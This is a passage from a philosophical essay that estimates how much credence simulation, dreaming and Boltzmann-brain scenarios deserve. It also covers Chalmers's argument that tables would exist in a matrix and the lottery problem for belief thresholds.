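Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, makes a similar reply to Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that simulated people could be conscious and that anyone would create many of them. Chalmers calls such obstacles "sim blockers". Even if you give only 10 per cent credence to conscious simulations being possible, and 10 per cent to people making lots of them, multiplying the two gives a 1 per cent credence that most humanlike beings are simulated. This assumes that the two questions are independent and there are no other obstacles. If you also give civilisations only a 10 per cent chance of surviving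 long enough, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent.

The indifference step is also controversial. Adlam points out that it presupposes a privileged way of assigning credences to who and where you are, and that science can use these credences like ordinary probabilities. Without such a way, you could accept that nearly everyone with your experiences is simulated and still not know how likely you are to be simulated.

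### Small simulations

In the article, Schwitzgebel asks whether a credence of 0.1 to 1 per cent in being simulated would plainly be too high. In the later book chapter, in *The Weirdness of the World*, he mentions only 0.1 per cent. He accepts for the sake of argument that a large, stable simulation wouldn't make most everyday beliefs false, so he counts a simulation as a sceptical scenario only if it is small or unstable. Such a simulation might contain only this room or this city, have started a few minutes ago, or have laws of nature that are about to fail. He gives a credence of about 0.1 per cent to being in a simulation of this kind, again within a factor of ten.

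In the book, the credence in being in a small or unstable simulation equals the credence in being in any simulation. This makes sense only if nearly all simulations are small or unstable, or if the figures are very rough. If only a tenth of simulations were small or unstable, the first credence should be closer to 0.01 per cent. Schwitzgebel is pessimistic because small simulations might be as easy to make as large ones. The game *SimCity* came with ready-made cities, and a simulator might likewise make many short-lived worlds as toys or experiments.

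Chalmers thinks small simulations would be harder to build than they sound. If only New York were simulated and you remembered a trip to San Francisco, the obvious way for the simulator to produce your detailed memories would be to simulate San Francisco and the people you met there. The same goes for news reports and video calls, so a simulation of one modern city would soon have to include much of the Earth. Chalmers allows that a simulation of someone just waking up, who hasn't yet begun to think about the past, might avoid this problem.

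His argument works better against long small simulations than against short ones. A simulator could run one large simulation, copy a person from it with all her memories, and start the copy in a single room a thousand times. Her memories would not have to be produced again each time. Schwitzgebel mentions copying people from a template in this way. If each copy were shut down after ten minutes, the simulator would never need to simulate a video call for her.

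### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms when scattered particles happen to come together. It would probably last only a moment, but it could have the same experiences and apparent memories as you. It is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our part of the universe might be a random fluctuation. The difficulty with this suggestion, as Carroll (2017) explains in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, is that small fluctuations are enormously more probable than large ones. If chance produced an observer, it would be far more likely to produce a lone brain than a whole galaxy with people in it.

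Carroll estimates that the chance of a Boltzmann brain forming in a given region and period is one in a number with more than 10⁶⁵ digits. In a universe that lasted only about as long as ours has so far, one would almost certainly never form. But Carroll also considers a universe that lasts for a number of seconds with more than 10¹²¹ digits. Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers there, even on Carroll's most generous estimate of about 10¹²⁴ of the latter. Because the numbers are so extreme, the proportion of observers who are Boltzmann brains is nearly always close to 0 or close to 1, and the exact definition of a brain hardly affects it.

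The standard cosmological model arguably describes a universe of the second kind, although Carroll argues that its main ingredient, a positive energy of empty space, isn't enough by itself to produce Boltzmann brains. In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani proposes trusting the model only within a limited domain. That seems sensible, since a theory can fit everything astronomers have observed and still be wrong about the very distant future.

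Schwitzgebel thinks cosmology is too unsettled for anyone to be extremely confident that Boltzmann brains are rare, and that the philosophical arguments for ignoring them are too uncertain to remove the remaining doubt. He doesn't try to calculate their proportion. He also considers a creator who doesn't mind deceiving us. In that case, you might be one of a million trial runs, or live on a temporary Earth that a cruel adolescent god made for entertainment. He assigns a total probability of about 0.1 per cent to all cosmological scenarios in which he is radically wrong about what seems obvious.

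Lastly, he keeps a small credence for what he calls wildcard scepticism, which covers scenarios that he has overlooked or should take more seriously. This resembles the catch-all proposition that de Canson recommends for possibilities you haven't thought of.

| Scenario | Grounds for taking it seriously | Schwitzgebel's credence |
|---|---|---|
| You are dreaming now | Some experts think dreams can be fully realistic | About 0.1% |
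| You are in a small or unstable simulation | Progress in computing, Bostrom's argument | About 0.1% |
| You are a Boltzmann brain, or another cosmological scenario is true | Unsettled cosmology | About 0.1% |
| Something he has overlooked | The limits of his knowledge | Small, no figure given |
| Aliens put your brain in a vat last night | None | Below 0.0001% |

The first three add up to at most 0.3 per cent, or less if they overlap. Your credence that there is no table in front of you could be even lower. A simulation that contained only your room would make most of your beliefs about the past false, but the table in it would be as real as one in a large simulation.

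### Evidence that undermines itself

If you are a Boltzmann brain, you have never read any cosmology and your memories of doing so are random, so your evidence that such brains exist is worthless. Carroll calls theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains "cognitively unstable", because you can't believe such a theory and also believe that you have good reasons for it. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, likewise object that the argument for Boltzmann brains relies on laws of nature that physicists worked out by trusting their records of the past, yet its conclusion is that those records are false.

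Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, finds a related fault in Bostrom's argument. The argument requires that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation, because otherwise we wouldn't know that anyone could run so many simulations. But it also requires that we lack good evidence about what we are made of, because otherwise we could point out that we are made of flesh. Birch calls this combination selective scepticism. Schwitzgebel also cites Lyle Crawford's objection that the more seriously you take the idea that you are simulated, the less reason you have to trust your beliefs about the future of computing.

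Bostrom's selectiveness has some justification. An ancestor simulation copies the simulators' own past, so its physics should resemble the physics outside, but simulated people would wrongly conclude that they were made of flesh. Chalmers similarly denies that the hypothesis that we are in an ordinary simulation undermines itself, as the Boltzmann brain hypothesis does. He thinks that your reasoning and most of your beliefs would still be reliable in a good simulation. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because suspecting that you are simulated means suspecting that someone made up your memories. Your memories would be made up if the simulation had started ten minutes ago, so his objection is strongest against the small, unstable simulations that Schwitzgebel counts as sceptical scenarios.

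Schwitzgebel replies with a story in which you live in a room without windows or doors and know the outside only from video screens. One day you see footage of yourself, apparently from a hidden camera. Then you see people laughing about how they have been fooling you, and a detailed account of how they did it. You should now become uncertain about everything on the screens, including this footage. If the screens are unreliable, the footage may be fake too, but it would be absurd to dismiss it for that reason and go back to trusting the screens completely.

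Elga (2025) explains why this is the right response in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*. In one example, you take a pill from what you believe is a bottle of aspirin, then read on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on labels. If you have taken Labelscramble, you can't trust the label, but if you haven't, you can trust it, and it says that you have. No opinion about which drug you took seems stable.

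The puzzle disappears when you ask how probable it was that you would seem to see this label. Elga describes three versions of the case:

1. Before you looked, you were certain that only Labelscramble could make you seem to see such a label. You should now be certain that you have taken it. You aren't relying on your ability to read labels, only on the fact that you wouldn't otherwise have had this experience.
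2. You had many suspicions that were about equally probable. The bottle might contain Labelscramble or another hallucinogen, someone might have mixed up the labels, or your eyesight might be failing. If each was equally likely to produce this experience, you should be confident that something is wrong but not what it is. With fifty such suspicions, your credence in Labelscramble would be about 0.02.
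3. Labelscramble makes people see random strings of letters, whereas a mislabelled bottle always carries the name of a real drug. Since you can read the label, you almost certainly haven't taken Labelscramble, although something is still wrong.

The evidence doesn't cancel itself out in any of these versions. The second version is closest to Schwitzgebel's position. He agrees that a credence above 50 per cent in being a Boltzmann brain would probably be unstable, because strange evidence that fits this scenario may fit dreams, simulations and madness equally well. A small credence spread over many scenarios doesn't have this problem.

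A rough calculation shows that the objection has little effect on a small credence. Suppose your science would justify a credence of *p* in a scenario if you trusted the science completely, but you count it only to the extent that you think the scenario is false. Your final credence *x* must then equal *p*(1 − *x*), so *x* is *p*/(1 + *p*), which is close to *p* when *p* is small.

| Credence if you trust the science completely | Credence after allowing for self-undermining |
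|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 |

This allowance reduces a credence of 1 by half and Bostrom's one in three by a quarter, but it reduces a credence of 0.1 per cent by only a thousandth of its value. It concedes more than the objection warrants, since Elga's first version shows that an unreliable source can sometimes fully support a hypothesis.

### Why you might still dismiss Boltzmann brains

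Dogramaci (2019), in *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?*, agrees that instability isn't enough reason to reject a hypothesis, but thinks cosmology gives you no reason to suspect that you are a Boltzmann brain in the first place. Even if most minds with your experiences are Boltzmann brains, it doesn't follow that you probably are one, because you have further evidence about yourself. The evidence from which you learn about Boltzmann brains also supports the belief that you live on Earth in a human body. Similarly, if you know that most birds can fly, you shouldn't conclude that a particular bird can fly when you also know that it is a penguin.

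Dogramaci contrasts this with a drug trial in which ninety per cent of the volunteers receive a drug that makes them hallucinate an apple and the rest receive a placebo. If you are in the trial and seem to see an apple, you should conclude that you are probably hallucinating. You can't argue that you see an apple and so must have had the placebo. Your knowledge of the trial doesn't depend on whether there is an apple, whereas your belief in Boltzmann brains depends on ordinary science, so you can't keep that belief if you reject the science.

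Dogramaci accepts the awkward consequence that all the Boltzmann brains with your experiences, which have the same evidence as you, would rationally but wrongly conclude that they were ordinary people. In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) later gave a Bayesian argument for a similar conclusion, that evidence that countless duplicates of you exist isn't evidence that you are one of them.

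If you find this hard to accept, you probably think that you should be indifferent between being yourself and being any of your duplicates. Even if you should be, there is another way to dismiss the scenario. Page (2017) argues in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives a very low probability to theories on which Boltzmann brains dominate. The main reason is that most Boltzmann brains would have chaotic experiences, like the random pictures in Huemer's argument about brains in vats.

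Suppose you start with equal credences in a small universe that contains only ordinary people and a large one in which almost everyone is a Boltzmann brain. Suppose also that ordinary people always have orderly experiences, but only one Boltzmann brain in a billion does. Under indifference, your orderly experience is about a billion times more probable in the small universe, so your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should fall from about 0.5 to about one in a billion. Most orderly experiences in the large universe would still belong to Boltzmann brains, as Dogramaci points out, but your orderly experience is strong evidence that you don't live there.

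Strangely, this gives anyone with orderly experiences a powerful argument against a cosmological theory without any astronomical observations. The argument also relies on a disputed rule for updating beliefs about who you are, as Elga acknowledges in using a similar model. *Realism about the external world* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to say you are either the ordinary observer or one of the Boltzmann brains, since all of them represent the same state of mind. You can instead ask what you will experience next, which might be ordinary life on Earth or a sudden blaze of radiation as everything falls apart. Waiting a minute to see wouldn't settle the matter, because a Boltzmann brain could also seem to remember having waited.

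### Whether 1 per cent is far too high

The arguments about Boltzmann brains are part of a strong case against Schwitzgebel's total. He says he can't be certain that the philosophical arguments for dismissing Boltzmann brains succeed. But Dogramaci's argument applies if you reject indifference, and Page's applies if you accept it, so being unsure about indifference doesn't by itself leave you with much reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain. The only view that might avoid both arguments is an intermediate one, on which you should give some weight to being one of your duplicates, but less than indifference requires.

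The simulation estimate is open to a similar objection. You can be in a small or unstable simulation only if simulated people can have experiences, civilisations survive long enough to create them, someone wants to create many lives like yours, and a good share of the simulations are small or unstable. If you treat these four conditions as independent and give each a credence of 0.1, the probability that all of them hold is one in ten thousand, a tenth of Schwitzgebel's figure. This is still within his range, but any further condition would lower it.

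Your current experience is more specific than an ordinary afternoon in an office. You are following several pages of connected argument, and you can go back and check the sums. Even if mundane dreams are common, dreams like this may be rare. If one in 4,000 experiences of this kind is a dream, multiplying by Schwitzgebel's 4 per cent means that your credence that you are dreaming should be 0.001 per cent.

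A critic can add that Schwitzgebel is much less cautious about the aliens, assigning them a probability of less than one in a million, although he admits he may be underestimating the evidence for them. If he can be that confident that the alien scenario is false, perhaps he can be equally confident that the other scenarios are false.

Schwitzgebel's best answer is that small doubts about an argument can matter more than its conclusion. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that Dogramaci or Page has shown that you can ignore Boltzmann brains, but would otherwise be 10 per cent confident that you are one. Your credence should then be about 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, which is Schwitzgebel's figure for all the cosmological scenarios together. To reduce it to one in a million, you would have to be 99.999 per cent sure that one of them is right, and hardly any philosophical argument deserves that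 much confidence. More generally, Schwitzgebel says that if you don't know how certain to be, you shouldn't be completely certain.

The same reasoning doesn't raise the figure for the aliens, because nobody has offered a serious argument that would make them 10 per cent probable if it were sound. But the estimate for Boltzmann brains depends heavily on that 10 per cent figure. Someone who would give them a probability of only 0.1 per cent even without Dogramaci's and Page's arguments would end up at one in 100,000.

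The upper end of Schwitzgebel's range is therefore hard to defend. His three main figures add up to only 0.3 per cent, and there are good reasons to lower at least those for simulations and cosmology. A total of around 0.1 per cent is easier to accept, and most of it should probably come from dreams, because everyone agrees that dreams happen and people have often been wrong about whether they were dreaming.

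## Whether ordinary beliefs would be false in the Matrix

Chalmers thinks that if you have always been in a matrix, there really is a table in front of you, and you are wrong only about what it is ultimately made of. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a matrix would contain no tables. Anyone who finds Chalmers's view at all plausible should therefore let the Matrix hypothesis reduce their confidence in perceptual beliefs by less than those calculations imply.

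### What tables would be made of

Chalmers builds the Matrix hypothesis out of three claims, none of which seems sceptical by itself:

1. Beings outside physical space and time created the physical world. Many religious people believe this, though the creators could also be fairly ordinary inhabitants of another universe.
2. Computation underlies physics. Just as molecules consist of atoms, electrons and photons consist of bits, which follow a program. Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have both proposed something like this as a theory of the actual universe.
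3. Your mind is outside physical space, but it receives perceptions from the physical world and sends actions back to it. Descartes believed roughly this.

None of these claims implies that there are no tables. Someone who comes to believe in God doesn't conclude that her furniture is an illusion. If electrons turned out to consist of bits, there would still be electrons, and tables made of them.

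Chalmers then combines the three claims and adds that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. He argues that this combination amounts to the Matrix hypothesis, because both describe a mind exchanging signals with a computation designed to simulate a world. So if your belief in the table is true on the combined claims, it is also true in a matrix.

One objection is that a simulation of a table isn't a table. Chalmers's reply relies on two principles that are narrower than the claim that simulating something always produces it. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world, with an element for every particle, could turn out to underlie real physics. The second is that it makes no difference what carries out the computation, or why anyone built it. If physicists found bits beneath electrons, they could conclude that electrons exist without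 knowing whether anyone intended the bits as a simulation. The computation must also cause your experiences in the right way, so Chalmers agrees that a computer-simulated world with nobody connected to it is only a simulation.

In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, Chalmers gives a shorter version of the argument. Photons are whatever does the job that photons do in our physics. If we are in a simulation, digital entities do that job, so photons are digital entities.

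### Looking at the vat from outside

The view that ordinary beliefs would be true in the Matrix is hard to accept if you picture a brain in a dark laboratory that believes it is walking in the sun. Chalmers replies that the brain is in the laboratory, but the person may not be. If Descartes was right that the mind is not in physical space, a person can likewise walk in the sun even though their mind is never there.

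Whether a belief is true also depends on what the person's words refer to. Before Neo escapes, he thinks he has hair, although the body in the pod is bald. Chalmers says Neo's word "hair" refers to the digital stuff he has always called hair, and he does have some of that. Likewise, when a lifelong resident of a matrix says "I am in Tucson", she is talking about the Tucson she knows, so her statement isn't false just because her brain is in New York.

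Chalmers also distinguishes two ways of thinking about the scenario. If you are in fact in a matrix, your hands are made of bits. But if you are not in one, "hands" refers to the biological kind, so you would have had no hands if you had been in a matrix. P(table | Matrix) is how confident you should be that there is a table on the supposition that you really are in a matrix, so it concerns the first case. Someone who pictures another person's vat and notices that there is no table in it is thinking about the second case.

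### When the envatment is recent

Chalmers's argument applies only if you have always been in the matrix. Suppose someone connected you to a simulation yesterday, and you now seem to be in a casino in Las Vegas. You learned the name "Las Vegas" in the outside world, so you believe you are in the Las Vegas out there. That belief is false, because you are in a laboratory in Tucson. Your belief that you are sitting at a card table is false for the same reason.

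If someone had connected you to a simulation yesterday, your older beliefs would still be true. Chalmers, for example, would still be right to believe that he was born in Sydney. He calls recent envatment a partial sceptical hypothesis because it makes only recently acquired beliefs false. He treats the possibility that you are dreaming now in the same way.

It isn't clear how long a person must spend in a matrix before her words start to refer to digital objects. A woman connected at age three who is now sixty has seen far more digital tables than wooden ones. Perhaps there is no exact moment when her belief that she is looking at a table becomes true. In Schwarz's coin case, you slowly turn into a brain in a vat over ten years. You have only just become one, so by "table" you would presumably still mean the wooden kind.

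### What a table in the Matrix does to the arithmetic

If there can be tables in a matrix, the second term in the law of total probability no longer disappears. With H for "there is a table" and M for the Matrix hypothesis, the amount of confidence that M costs you is

P(M) × (P(H | not M) − P(H | M))

Suppose again that your credence in M is 0.01 and that P(H | not M) is 0.999:

| P(H given M) | Credence in the table | Confidence lost to M |
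|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98901 | 0.00999 |
| 0.5 | 0.99401 | 0.00499 |
| 0.9 | 0.99801 | 0.00099 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |

If P(H | M) is 0.9, the Matrix hypothesis lowers your confidence by about 0.001, a tenth of the amount it would if there were no tables in a matrix. In the last row, it doesn't reduce your confidence at all, because a table is just as probable in a matrix as outside one.

The right value of P(H | M) depends mostly on how convincing you find Chalmers's argument. If you are 90 per cent sure that he is right, and would have only ordinary doubts about the table if he is, P(H | M) is about 0.9. Even if you think he is as likely to be wrong as right, the Matrix hypothesis reduces your confidence in H by only about half as much as it would if H were certainly false in the Matrix.

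The value of P(H | M) matters most to people who give the Matrix hypothesis a high credence. At Chalmers's own credence of about 25 per cent, your credence in the table would be 0.749 if P(H | M) were 0, and 0.974 if it were 0.9. His argument makes almost no difference to someone who gives sceptical scenarios a total credence of 0.1 per cent, mostly because she might be dreaming, since he agrees that a table in a present dream isn't the sort of table she has in mind. With the figures above, a credence of 0.001 in dreaming or recent envatment lowers your credence in the table as much as a credence of 0.01 in a lifelong matrix.

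### Whether a simulated table takes up space

Tables have shapes and locations, but nothing in a computer has to be table-shaped. Several critics of Chalmers have focused on this point.

Terence Horgan's objection comes from a theory in Horgan and Tienson (2002), on which how an experience feels determines what the world must be like for it to be accurate. Suppose you see a picture hanging crooked, and a brain in a vat has an experience that feels exactly the same. On this theory, each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the subject. Horgan and Tienson allow that, in another sense, accuracy also depends on which particular picture the subject is looking at. But if the brain has no picture in front of it, its experience is inaccurate, however long it has been in the vat.

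In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, his 2024 reply to this and other criticisms, Chalmers partly agrees. He thinks experience presents the world as a kind of Eden, in which colours are simple qualities spread over surfaces and space is a single fixed container. In a matrix, nothing would be as experience presents it in that sense. But physics has already shown that we don't live in Eden. Apples are red even though they lack the simple quality of redness, and Michael Jordan is over six feet tall even though space isn't a fixed container. Our ordinary beliefs must therefore require less of the world than our experiences seem to, and Chalmers thinks those beliefs could be true in a matrix.

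Horgan accepts this kind of account for colour but not for space, because he thinks the space we experience really exists. Chalmers replies that we experience space as the same for everyone, whereas in relativity distances depend on the observer's frame of reference. This is a good reply, but Horgan could answer that relativity replaced our idea of space with something fairly similar, while the bits that make up a simulated table could be scattered all over a machine. But as Chalmers points out in his original article, physicists take seriously the idea that space emerges from something that isn't spatial, and they wouldn't stop believing in tables if it proved true. So tables don't need space at the most basic level. It is harder to be sure that everything with the right pattern of causes and effects would count as a space with tables in it.

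Christopher Peacocke argues that this pattern isn't enough. Chalmers thinks that space is whatever plays a certain role. Things move through it continuously, nearby things affect each other more than distant ones, and it causes our experiences of distance. Peacocke imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds, in which a sound can change pitch gradually and affects only other sounds of similar pitch. Pitch plays the first two parts of the role, but a high note isn't literally far away from a low one. So the third part seems to be needed, but Peacocke thinks it makes the account circular, because we can't say what an experience of distance is without mentioning distance.

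Chalmers answers the charge of circularity by again distinguishing two kinds of space. Our experiences are of the space of Eden, but the account is meant to identify the space we actually live in, so it doesn't assume what it is supposed to explain. He also imagines us discovering that one of the three dimensions of our own world had always been pitch, and that differences in pitch had caused all our experiences along that dimension. He thinks we would say we had learned something surprising about space, and would go on believing that our tables were three-dimensional.

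This seems right, and the case resembles the lifelong Matrix more closely than Peacocke's version does. Chalmers admits that the answer is less clear if pitch plays no part in our perception of space, which limits what he can claim about space in general. A matrix, however, causes its residents' experiences of distance.

Peacocke also thinks that we can know we are not in a simulation. He argues that you can see that something is a cube, and if philosophical reflection shows that simulated cubes aren't cubes, it follows that you aren't in a simulation. This argument fails if Chalmers is right that simulated cubes are cubes. Chalmers also has a reply that doesn't depend on that claim. If you knew that nine in ten of the apparent zebras in zoos were holograms, you should be 90 per cent confident that you were looking at a hologram, even if you were looking at a real zebra. Similarly, if you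 knew that most people with experiences like yours were in simulations, seeing a cube couldn't make it reasonable to be confident that you weren't. This reply works only against someone who already has grounds for thinking that there are many simulated people, which is why Chalmers relies on a version of Bostrom's argument.

### Whether it is only a change of words

In a review of *Reality+*, Avnur (2022) raises a different worry. Suppose a sceptic invents the word "tabby" for anything that plays the causal role of a table, whatever it is made of. She can agree with Chalmers that there is a tabby in front of her while still denying that she knows there is a table. She and Chalmers can rule out the same possibilities. Neither knows whether the experience is caused by a piece of wood, a computer or a demon's idea, and Avnur thinks this ignorance is what made scepticism troubling in the first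 place.

The objection is partly right about credences. If your credence in the Matrix hypothesis is 0.01, your credence that there is an unsimulated table in front of you can't be higher than 0.99, even if Chalmers is right. His argument can raise only your credence that there is a table of some kind.

But most people who believe that there is a table have no opinion about what underlies its particles. They expect to be able to put a cup on it and find it there tomorrow, and they expect other people to see it too. A table in a complete and lasting simulation meets these expectations. The sceptic was supposed to challenge the belief people actually have, and if Chalmers is right about the word "table", that belief is safer than the belief in an unsimulated table. Avnur's objection is stronger when applied to people. Chalmers suggests in *Reality+* that other people might exist even if they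 weren't conscious, but as Avnur points out, this would not reassure anyone who worries about whether other people have minds.

### Small and brief simulations

Chalmers's argument covers a simulation of an entire world, from the Big Bang onwards. But his initial definition of the Matrix hypothesis requires only that you have always been in a matrix, which could be true if someone created you in one five minutes ago, complete with memories. He can stipulate that a matrix must simulate a whole world, but anyone who accepts the stipulation still needs a separate credence for smaller simulations.

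Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, calls a simulation catastrophically small if a large share of your everyday beliefs would be false because the things they are about don't exist. His examples include simulations of a single city, simulations that started recently, and simulations in which most of the people are figures without experiences. He argues that a substantial share of whatever credence you give to being in a simulation should go to catastrophically small ones, and suggests that this share might be 10, 50 or even 90 per cent.

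His argument doesn't depend on knowing what simulators are like, because if we have no idea, we can't be confident that they make large simulations. He also doesn't think we may take it for granted that billions of people exist, as some philosophers who defend basic certainties would suggest. Learning that you were in a simulation should make you reconsider such certainties.

Chalmers argues that large simulations are simpler, because the simulator only has to choose laws of nature and let them run. In his original article, he adds that small or recent simulations need two explanations where a complete simulation needs one. In a simulation of your neighbourhood, for example, your beliefs about your street and about Australia have quite different causes. Schwitzgebel replies that simple laws are only one kind of simplicity, and that a planet contains many more objects than a city. He also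 points out that Chalmers allows for simulators who save money by simulating the Earth and faking the stars. Simulators interested only in one city could save more by faking everything outside it. If the residents noticed a mistake, the simulators could correct it and rewrite the residents' memories.

Chalmers classes this last trick as mind control and sets it aside because it can happen with or without a simulation. That is a reasonable way to divide the subject, but it doesn't make the scenario less probable. His earlier point, that convincing memories of distant people would require simulating those people, is a better reason to doubt that anyone could run a small simulation for long.

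His other argument is based on the number of people in each kind of simulation. Suppose there are a million simulations of one person alone in a room, and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. Only about one simulated person in a thousand is in a small simulation, so if you are equally likely to be any of these people, you are probably in the large one. Schwitzgebel accepts that this argument has some weight, but thinks that small simulations' lower resource needs might outweigh it. Chalmers replies that he has already allowed for those lower needs by supposing that there are a million times as many small simulations.

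A million may not be enough, however. If simulating each person takes the same amount of computation per minute, the computation needed to simulate one person for eighty years could simulate about four million people for ten minutes each. Simulators who divided their computation equally between full lives and ten-minute ones would therefore create far more people with ten-minute lives. Both groups would live through the same total number of minutes, so neither would be favoured if you asked which simulated minute you are living through. Chalmers thinks simulators would have less reason to create people who exist so briefly, since large simulations are more useful for science and prediction. He is fairly confident that a simulation would be large, but allows at least a one in ten chance that it would be small. Schwitzgebel counts 10 per cent as substantial, so the two disagree less on this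 question than they first appear to.

*Illusory World Skepticism* (Schneider 2024) emphasises a different danger, that an artificial intelligence might run a simulation to deceive us. Chalmers replies that wanting to deceive people isn't enough to make their beliefs false. The machines in *The Matrix* may think they have fooled everyone into believing in tables, but if he is right, that belief is true and the machines have made a philosophical mistake. They could still deceive people by spreading false news, as people already do.

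### Which beliefs are most at risk

A small simulation hardly threatens your belief that there is a table in front of you. If the simulation contains your room, it contains the table. Your beliefs about last year and about other continents are much more exposed. The table below assumes that Chalmers is right about simulated objects:

| Scenario | "There is a table here" | "I had a childhood" | "Australia exists" |
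|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong simulation of a whole world | True | True | True |
| Recent envatment, or a dream now | False | True | True |
| Whole Earth, started this year | True | False | True |
| One distant city, running for a century | True | True if you grew up there | False |
| One room for ten minutes | True | False | False |
| Experiences with no cause at all | False | False | False |

Chalmers calls the last row the Chaos hypothesis, in which your experiences occur at random and are orderly only by chance. He thinks this is the only clear case in which all your positive beliefs about the external world would be false, and that it is extraordinarily improbable because nothing would explain the order. A Boltzmann brain would be in much the same position.

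The second and third rows give nearly opposite results. If someone connected you to a matrix yesterday, you are right about your past but wrong about the room you seem to be in. If someone created you and your whole world yesterday, the reverse is true. Chalmers concludes that *The Truman Show*, whose hero grows up on a film set among actors, is more disturbing than *The Matrix*. Truman is right about the tables in front of him but badly wrong about almost everything further away.

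Beliefs about a thing's details can be false even when the thing exists. A simulation might include tables and books but not atoms, in which case you would be right that there is a table but wrong about its chemistry. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers also says that many or most simulations would probably cover only part of human history, so your belief that Julius Caesar existed is less secure than your belief that your grandmother did.

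Even in a simulation of the whole Earth, your belief that other people are conscious could be false. Grace Helton argues that simulators might make only you conscious, to save effort or to avoid causing suffering. Chalmers agrees that his argument about tables doesn't rule this out, because the right pattern of causes and effects may be enough for a table but not for a mind. He answers with another count of people, since even a million simulations with one conscious person each would contain far fewer conscious people than one simulation with a billion.

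Suppose your credence that you have always been in a simulation is 0.01, a tenth of which is for small or brief simulations, and your credence that you are dreaming now is 0.001. If Chalmers is right about simulated objects, your confidence that there is a table falls by about 0.001, nearly all of it because you might be dreaming. Your confidence that you had a childhood falls by up to 0.001 because you might be in a small or brief simulation. Your confidence that you had breakfast at this table today could fall by 0.002, since either possibility might make that belief false. If small and brief simulations get nine tenths of the simulation credence, the highest of Schwitzgebel's figures, your confidence that you had a childhood could fall by 0.009. That is almost as much as the Matrix hypothesis would reduce your confidence in the table if Chalmers were wrong.

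## What a small loss of confidence means for belief, knowledge and action

If ordinary doubts alone would give you a credence of 0.999 that there is a table in front of you, adding a credence of 0.01 that you are in a matrix without tables lowers it to 0.98901. You would probably still say you believe there is a table, and perhaps that you know it, and you would still put your cup down on it. Whether you would be right depends on what belief, knowledge and sensible action require.

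### Belief as confidence above a threshold

According to the threshold view, to believe something is simply to be confident enough that it is true. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, takes the view from Richard Foley, who inferred from it that a belief is rational exactly when a sufficiently high credence is rational. Foley called this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. Philosophers place the threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 1 but disagree about where, and some think it varies with the situation.

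Losing 0.01 of your confidence ends a belief only if the threshold for belief lies between your old credence and your new one. With a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95, you still believe there is a table. For your confidence to fall below 0.9, you would have to give the Matrix hypothesis a credence of almost 0.1.

If belief required a confidence of at least 0.99, you would no longer believe that there is a table, or anything else that the hypothesis would make false, however carefully you checked. If you had no beliefs left about your surroundings but were still almost 99 per cent confident of most of what you used to believe about them, you would have good reason to think the threshold was too high.

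A small doubt led Schwitzgebel to stop calling himself an atheist and start calling himself an agnostic. He had been about 99.9 per cent confident that there is no god, roughly as confident as he was that his car was where he had parked it. He then noticed that if one of the sceptical cosmological scenarios is true, the chance that a god exists might be 10 or even 50 per cent. Someone who gives those scenarios a credence of 1 per cent should therefore have a credence of at least 0.1 per cent that a god exists, on those grounds alone. He also considered the gods of less sceptical cosmologies and the managers of a possible simulation, whose powers would make them gods in his view. If a confidence of 0.95 is enough for belief, he might still count as an atheist.

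### The lottery problem

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, your credence that it will lose should be 0.999, which is higher than your credence that there is a table. So if you are confident enough to believe that there is a table, you are confident enough to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If you may also combine your rational beliefs into one, you may believe that all the tickets will lose, even though you know that one will win.

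Many defenders of the threshold view reply that you may not always combine your beliefs. Silva gives the example of twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all twelve are true is only about 0.28, so it seems reasonable to believe each claim and doubt the whole list. (The risk from the Matrix doesn't grow in this way, because it threatens all your beliefs about furniture together.)

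This reply avoids the contradiction, but many people feel that before the draw you aren't justified in believing even that ticket 1 will lose. If a probability of 0.999 isn't enough to justify that belief, a sceptic can say that you aren't justified in rejecting the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis just because it is improbable. Huemer argues that the hypothesis is very improbable, so he has to answer this objection.

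He compares the ticket with his car. He vividly remembers recently parking it outside the building, and he seems justified in believing it is still there, even though this may be less probable than that ticket 1 will lose. He suggests that the difference lies in what you know about your reasons. You know that some ticket will win, and that you have exactly the same reason to think the winning ticket will lose as you have for ticket 1. So you know that your reason supports a falsehood in another case. You know nothing like this about your reasons for rejecting the vat hypothesis. It would be different if you knew you were in one of a thousand sceptical scenarios and dismissed each one only because there were so many others.

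This account of the vat is plausible, but Huemer's own example is a problem for it. Thieves steal parked cars every day, and many of the owners vividly remember where they parked. So Huemer knows that somebody else has reasons just like his for a false belief. Either he isn't justified in believing that his car is outside, or he has to explain why another person's car matters less to his justification than another ticket does in a lottery.

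Dreams raise the same difficulty. If you have often dreamt that you were awake in an ordinary room, you know that reasons similar to your present ones have misled you before. How closely this resembles a lottery depends on how realistic those dreams were. If they were as detailed and stable as your present experience, Huemer's account suggests that you shouldn't believe outright that you are awake, even if your credence that you are is 0.999.

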